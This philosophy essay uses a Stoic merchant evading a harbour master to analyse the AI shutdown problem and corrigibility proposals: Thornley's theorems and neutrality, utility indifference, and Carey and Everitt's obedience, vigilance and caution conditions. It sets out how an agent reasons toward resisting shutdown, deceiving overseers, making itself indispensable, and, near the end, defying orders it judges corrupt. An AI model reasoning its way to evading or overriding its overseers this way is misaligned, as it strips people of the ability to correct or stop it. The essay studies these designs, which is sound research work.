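Ferrero (2009), in *Conditional Intentions*, draws a similar distinction with examples from Mozart's *Don Giovanni*. Donna Elvira, whom Giovanni has abandoned, sings that if she finds him and he does not return to her, she will tear out his heart. Finding him is a precondition, since she cannot kill him otherwise. The condition that he does not return to her restricts what she intends. She could still kill him if he came back, but she does not mean to.

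The two kinds of condition differ in whether an agent may keep the condition from being met. Elvira would be abandoning her plan if she shut herself away where she could never meet Giovanni, and a merchant who really intends to sail cannot ask a friend to have the ship detained. A restrictive condition allows this kind of prevention. Masetto, a peasant, intends to beat Giovanni if he tries to seduce Masetto's fiancée, and Ferrero thinks it perfectly reasonable for Masetto to do his best to prevent the attempt.

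Suppose the merchant forms a genuine conditional intention to stay in port if the harbour master orders him to. On Ferrero's account, he may try to prevent the order as long as he could still obey it if it came. That condition probably rules out leaving at four in the morning, because the order might still come at dawn, when he would be too far out to obey. But it allows him to pay the clerk to lose the complaint, which most people would think worse than leaving early.

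Ferrero also denies that anyone can carry out a conditional intention by making its condition false. A nurse who intends to change a patient's dressing tomorrow if he is still alive does not carry out that intention by killing him tonight. Her intention becomes moot, meaning it lapses with nothing achieved. This counts against the view that a merchant who plans to "sail unless prevented" gets what he wanted when the harbour master detains him.

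Kirk Ludwig and Ferrero disagree about what makes an intention conditional. Ludwig, like Davidson, appeals to the agent's reasons for acting, while Ferrero, in *Ludwig on Conditional Actions*, prefers a formal definition. Asking about reasons seems to help here. If the merchant would stay because an order usually means there is fever on board, losing the complaint removes the warning but not the fever. If he would stay only to avoid a fine, he has a good reason to obey the order if it comes, but also every reason to make sure that nobody gives it.

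His intention to stay will also have exceptions, as Seneca's promises did. Ferrero holds that most intentions have unspoken conditions, and Klass, in *Legal Theory*, suggests that nobody ever intends to do something no matter what happens.

### Seven against nine

Suppose the voyage is worth 10 to the merchant if he completes it and 0 if the harbour master detains him. He puts the chance of detention at 0.3. He can make sure that no detention order reaches him, but doing so would reduce the voyage's value to him by 1. For a Stoic, these values measure only how much the merchant prefers one indifferent thing to another.

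A merchant who waits can expect 0.7 × 10 = 7, while evading the order gets him 10 − 1 = 9. So if he merely expects that something may stop him, and chooses by these figures, he will evade the order.

The same reasoning works for other numbers. If the voyage is worth *V*, the chance of detention is *p* and evasion costs *c*, then waiting is worth (1 − *p*)*V* and evading is worth *V* − *c*. Evading is better when *pV* is greater than *c*, which in this case means when the chance of detention is above 0.1. The more likely the merchant thinks detention is, the more he has to gain by evading it, so Seneca's advice to expect obstacles does not make him more willing to be stopped.

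In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) proves three theorems about how widely this problem arises. In his basic case, an agent has a shutdown button. It can leave the button alone, try to prevent people from pressing it, or try to get them to press it. Its choice affects only the chance that somebody presses the button. Thornley and the other theorists of the shutdown problem write about machines and do not draw the comparison with a Stoic merchant, but the merchant's decision has much the same structure.

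The first theorem shows that, under some modest assumptions, an agent that prefers the button to stay unpressed will try to prevent the pressing, and an agent that prefers it pressed will try to cause the pressing. One such assumption is that the agent's preference between two options does not depend on what else is available. The second theorem suggests that an agent discriminating enough to be useful will often have one of these preferences. According to the third, an agent patient enough to be useful will accept a loss now to influence whether the button is pressed later, and a more patient agent will accept a larger loss.

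Whether the merchant tries evasion depends partly on his patience. If he values tomorrow's profit at only a quarter of its size, evasion gains him 0.3 × 2.5 = 0.75, which is less than it costs, so he stays put. But someone that impatient would seldom think it worth loading a ship.

### Obeying an order once it comes

Now suppose the merchant resolves to obey any order he receives. This changes his plans. Before the resolution, if he could cut his mooring ropes after the order for the same cost of 1, his best plan was to wait and see. He would have sailed freely seven times in ten and cut the ropes the other three, for an average of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 9 = 9.7.

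The resolution rules out that plan. His remaining options are waiting, which is worth 7, and leaving in the night, which is worth 9, so he leaves, although most of the time no order would have come. An honest man whose only commitment is to obey has a stronger reason to be out of earshot of the harbour master than a scoundrel, who can stay and hear the decision.

### Leaving the order to the harbour master

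To close this gap, the merchant can also promise not to prevent the order. He then has to wait, which is worth 7, and the promise leaves him 2 worse off on average. He may keep it because he has given his word, as Regulus did. But he would still rather evade the order, so he will be tempted to read the promise narrowly.

But the promise, read too broadly, would forbid him to pay his port dues. Suppose that paying them costs 0.5 and reduces the chance of detention from 0.3 to 0.1. Paying and then waiting is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.5 = 8.5, and it also suits the harbour master. In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) draws the relevant distinction for machines. An agent resists shutdown if it avoids an early shutdown by manipulating its user, but not if it does so by satisfying the user.

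In 2015 Nate Soares and colleagues called an agent "corrigible" if it accepts correction from outside. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, quote the group's requirements. The agent must at least tolerate its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off, and must not try to manipulate or deceive them. It should tend to repair broken safety measures, or at least report them, and it must preserve the programmers' ability to shut it down even when it creates other agents. Murray (2017), in *Stoic Ethics for Artificial Agents*, suggests that corrigibility could count as a type of modesty, which the Stoics placed under temperance. A modest merchant would more readily believe he was wrong about the fever, though he would still need a reason to wait until dawn.

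Carey and Everitt replace the list with three conditions:

- *Obedience.* If the person in charge told the agent to stop, it would certainly stop.
- *Vigilance.* The agent makes sure that the person asks it to stop whenever, on the information that person has, stopping would be better than letting it go on.
- *Caution.* Stopping the agent would do no harm on average.

An agent that meets all three conditions provably does no harm on average. Whenever going on looks worse than stopping, a vigilant person gives the order and the agent stops. In all other cases, going on is at least as good as stopping. The agent therefore does at least as well overall as if it had always stopped, which by the third condition would have done no harm.

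Each condition blocks a trick the merchant might try. Obedience depends on what he would do if the order came, even if nobody gives it. Carey and Everitt also define a weaker kind of obedience that covers only orders actually given. A merchant who is gone by four satisfies the weaker version if the harbour master then gives no order, but he fails the full one, because his mooring would be empty if an order came at dawn.

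If the merchant hides a sick sailor below deck, he might still obey any order, but he has tried to deceive the harbour master into not giving one. The vigilance condition is meant to exclude this deception. The caution condition rules out making himself indispensable, for example by taking all the medicine in Piraeus on board so that nobody dares to detain him.

Carey and Everitt contrast such an agent with one that stops whenever stopping is best, whatever anyone tells it. Their example is a chatbot that manipulates its user, works out what the user really values, and then does the opposite of what the manipulated user says. The chatbot stops at the right times, but a user who came to care mainly about being obeyed would be badly served and have no way to make it comply. Similarly, if a merchant applies Seneca's reservation "if I ought" by staying in port only when he himself thinks he ought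 to, the harbour master has no more control over him than the user has over the chatbot.

These definitions have a weakness, which is that both vigilance and caution refer to what is really good for the person in charge. Carey and Everitt admit that an agent that already knew this would need instructions much less. They hope that other methods, such as having the agent explain the consequences of its plans, can come close enough. The merchant can do something similar by telling the harbour master what he is carrying and who is ill, and letting the harbour master decide.

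### Not minding detention

The merchant might instead stop minding whether the harbour master detains him. If he counts detention as worth 10, the same as a completed voyage, then waiting is worth 10 whatever happens and evading is worth 9, so he waits without needing a promise. He must still count staying at home by choice as worth 0, or he would never load the ship.

Stoic doctrine does not by itself leave an agent with no preference between making a voyage and being delayed. A Stoic still selects the voyage, and to rank the two equally he would have to side with Aristo of Chios, who treated all indifferents alike.

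Changes in the value of the voyage can also easily undo this attitude. Suppose that news from Rhodes raises that value to 14, while he still counts detention as worth 10. Waiting is now worth 0.7 × 14 + 0.3 × 10 = 12.8, and evading is worth 13, so he evades detention. If the value of the voyage falls to 8 instead, waiting is worth 8.6. He then has a reason to bribe the harbour master to detain him, since a bribe that costs 1 would leave him with 9.

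Thornley calls this a knife edge, because the agent will resist or seek shutdown unless it values being shut down and continuing exactly equally. The utility indifference method tries to keep the two equal by giving the agent extra utility for being shut down. The amount depends on the utility the agent would otherwise have expected, so if the price of oil rises, the merchant gets more utility for being stopped.

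Carey and Everitt object that, before any order comes, the agent plans as if none could come, so it has no reason to prepare for one. A merchant like this would not keep the heavy ropes he needs only when the authorities detain him, and he might hire a captain who ignores orders. In a later version, causal indifference, the agent prepares both for receiving an order and for not receiving one, but plans as if it could not affect which happens. That merchant would keep his ropes and choose a more obedient captain, but he would still have no reason to tell the harbour master about the fever.

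### Ignoring the odds

Thornley's 2025 proposal avoids the knife edge by making the agent ignore the probability of being stopped when it compares plans. Suppose that evasion nearly always succeeds but has a slight chance of failing. The merchant compares his plans separately for each outcome. If nobody stops him, waiting gives him 10 and evading gives him 9. If the harbour master stops him, waiting gives him 0 and evading gives him −1, because he has paid for an evasion that failed. Waiting is better by 1 in both cases, so he waits, and the same is true if the voyage becomes worth 14 or 8.

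The proposal relies on the agent having preferences between possible "lives" that end at the same time, but none between lives that end at different times. By "no preference", Thornley means only that the agent would choose at random, which is not the same as valuing the options equally. A person might choose at random between pistachio and mint ice cream, and also between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, yet always choose mint with chocolate chips over plain mint. Similarly, the merchant prefers a voyage worth 10 to one worth 9, but has no preference between either voyage and detention.

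Thornley then argues that a competent agent will not give anything up to change the chances of outcomes if it has no preference between them. If an ice-cream seller spins a wheel to pick your flavour, and you have no preference among the flavours on it, you will not pay him a dollar to bias the spin. So an agent with no preference about when it stops will not give anything up to make stopping less likely. Thornley calls this property neutrality.

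This looks like a familiar mistake. In an example from the philosopher James Joyce, a shady character asks for $10 to protect your parked car. Whether you come back to an intact windscreen or a broken one, you would rather not have paid. It doesn't follow that you should refuse, because paying makes a broken windscreen much less likely. Likewise, evading makes detention much less likely.

Thornley replies that you should pay because you would rather lose $10 than a windscreen, whereas the neutral agent has no preference between being stopped and carrying on. The reply is sound, but the merchant would have to give up a lot to be neutral in this way. He could still work hard to make the voyage go well if it happens, but he could not prefer sailing to being stopped by the harbour master. Chrysippus did prefer health to illness while the future was unclear, so he was not neutral about health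 in Thornley's sense.

A swindler could also exploit such a merchant. Suppose the merchant holds a voyage worth 10 and has no preference between that and detention, so he may agree to swap the voyage for detention. He has no preference between detention and a voyage worth 9 either, so he may swap again and end up with 9 when he could have kept 10. Thornley answers that the agent can make a plan and stick to it, refusing trades that would leave it worse off than where it started. Some philosophers think it is irrational to let past choices influence later ones in this way. Thornley says that for a machine, all that matters is whether engineers can build it to behave like this. The answer should work for the merchant too, since anyone who keeps a promise lets a past choice influence a later one.

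A more serious objection concerns what the agent learns from succeeding. Suppose that if the merchant slips away, he concludes that he has a talent for it and will do better on every later voyage. Evading is then worth 14 if nobody stops him and −1 if somebody does, while waiting is worth 10 and 0 respectively. Neither plan is better in both cases, so neutrality doesn't determine which he should choose. For such cases, Thornley adds a rule that the agent should add up each plan's values without weighting them by probability. Waiting totals 10 and evading totals 13, so the merchant evades.

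Thornley answers that escaping with almost no effort would be even better evidence of talent. An agent that reasons this way will therefore prefer a token effort, which will almost certainly fail. In Thornley's figures, it raises the chance of avoiding an early shutdown by only one in ten thousand. Thornley also expects agents to be less certain about what people will permit than about their own abilities, so waiting and then being allowed to continue would be the more encouraging news. This may not hold for a merchant who knows the harbour master well.

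Ignoring the odds can lead to bad decisions that have nothing to do with evasion. Suppose the merchant could carry fresh figs, worth 16 if he sails but −5 if the harbour master detains him and they rot. Oil is worth 10 if he sails and 0 if he is detained. By Thornley's adding rule, figs score 11 and oil scores 10, so he loads the figs. He would load them even if he thought the chance of detention was 0.9, when figs are worth −2.9 on average and oil is worth 1. Someone could train him beforehand to give detention more weight, but under the rule that weight would not change when he heard about the complaint, so he would have to disregard the forecast that Seneca told him to make.

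### When evasion costs nothing

On a foggy night with a good tide, the merchant might lose nothing by slipping away. The table lists the value of waiting, then the value of evading.

| The merchant's commitment | Evading costs 1 | Evading is free |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond expecting possible failure | 7 against 9: evades | 7 against 10: evades |
| Obeys any order he receives | 7 against 9: evades | 7 against 10: evades |
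| Also does nothing to prevent the order | Waits, for 7 | Waits, for 7 |
| Counts detention as worth 10 | 10 against 9: waits | 10 against 10: no preference |
| Ignores the odds | 10 against 9 if not stopped, 0 against −1 if stopped: waits | 10 against 10, 0 against 0: no preference |

If evasion costs nothing, a merchant who doesn't mind detention has no reason to stay in port, and neither does one who ignores the odds of it. Either might leave on a whim, and would certainly leave if going early saved him a little money. Only the promise not to prevent the order gives him a reason to stay, because it forbids him to prevent it whatever he would save or spend by doing so.

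Thornley accepts that neutrality gives no guarantee in such cases but thinks they are rare, since resisting nearly always takes some time or energy that the agent could use for something else. An agent may also resist by accident. In one of Thornley's examples, a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips builds its factory on top of its own shutdown button because that is the most convenient site. Thornley recommends providing several ways to shut an agent down, so that it is unlikely to block them all by chance. A harbour master worried about ships that leave early for the tide could similarly put a chain across the harbour mouth.

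People can also attach a penalty to resistance, and Thornley points out that even a weak dislike of resisting would help. Suppose the merchant feels slightly ashamed of sneaking off, and counts the shame as a loss of 0.1. If he weighs the odds in the ordinary way, evasion still gains him 3, and the shame makes almost no difference. If he ignores the odds, waiting is better by 0.1 whether or not anyone stops him, so he stays. So a half-hearted promise that would fail by itself can be enough for a merchant who is already neutral.

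### Whose orders to accept

A merchant who was neutral about every way his voyage might end would not pay a guard to protect his sails from a thief, so he should be neutral only about the harbour master's orders. Thornley's condition does not make this distinction, because it concerns when the agent shuts down, not who shuts it down. In the 2024 paper, Thornley assumes for simplicity that all humans want the same things, though he acknowledges that this is false.

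Carey and Everitt say that some users will make harmful requests, so designers must sometimes limit users' control. They suggest that control through a democratic process may be better, but accept that it could also produce inappropriate requests. The Stoic examples suggest considering the office of the person who interrupts, as Helvidius did when he granted that the emperor could expel him from the Senate. But an official who holds office legitimately can still take a bribe.

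Suppose the 0.3 chance of detention consists of a 0.2 chance of a proper order, issued because there is fever on board, and a 0.1 chance of a corrupt one. If the merchant always yields, he loses 0.1 × 10 = 1 on average to corrupt orders. He could avoid this loss by defying any order he believed to be corrupt. But if he also mistook a quarter of the proper orders for corrupt ones, he would have a 0.05 chance of carrying fever to Rhodes.

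If the fever did harm of 40, against his profit of 10, his mistakes would cause an average net loss of 0.05 × 30 = 1.5 across everyone concerned, and it would be better for him always to yield. If the harm were only 20, the loss would be 0.5, and he should trust his own judgement. He will probably underestimate how often he is wrong, because he wants to sail.

Obeying and then appealing may be better still. If a magistrate releases the ship a week later, when the voyage is still worth 7, the merchant loses 3 instead of 10 to a corrupt order, or 0.3 on average, and no ship carries fever out of the port. This works only if the magistrate is honest and the cargo can wait.

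Carey and Everitt's caution condition involves considering how stopping would affect other people before relying on an agent's obedience. They point out that suddenly switching off a system that runs an electricity network could be dangerous. Similarly, a starving city cannot wait a week for grain, so a merchant taking it there should hesitate to promise that he will stay in port whenever an official tells him to, or should at least arrange for another ship to carry the grain if he cannot.

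A Stoic merchant carrying oil can more freely promise to accept an interruption, though a corrupt order to stop would still do harm. He may accept his own lost profit calmly, but his sailors would also lose their wages, and he owes it to them to appeal.
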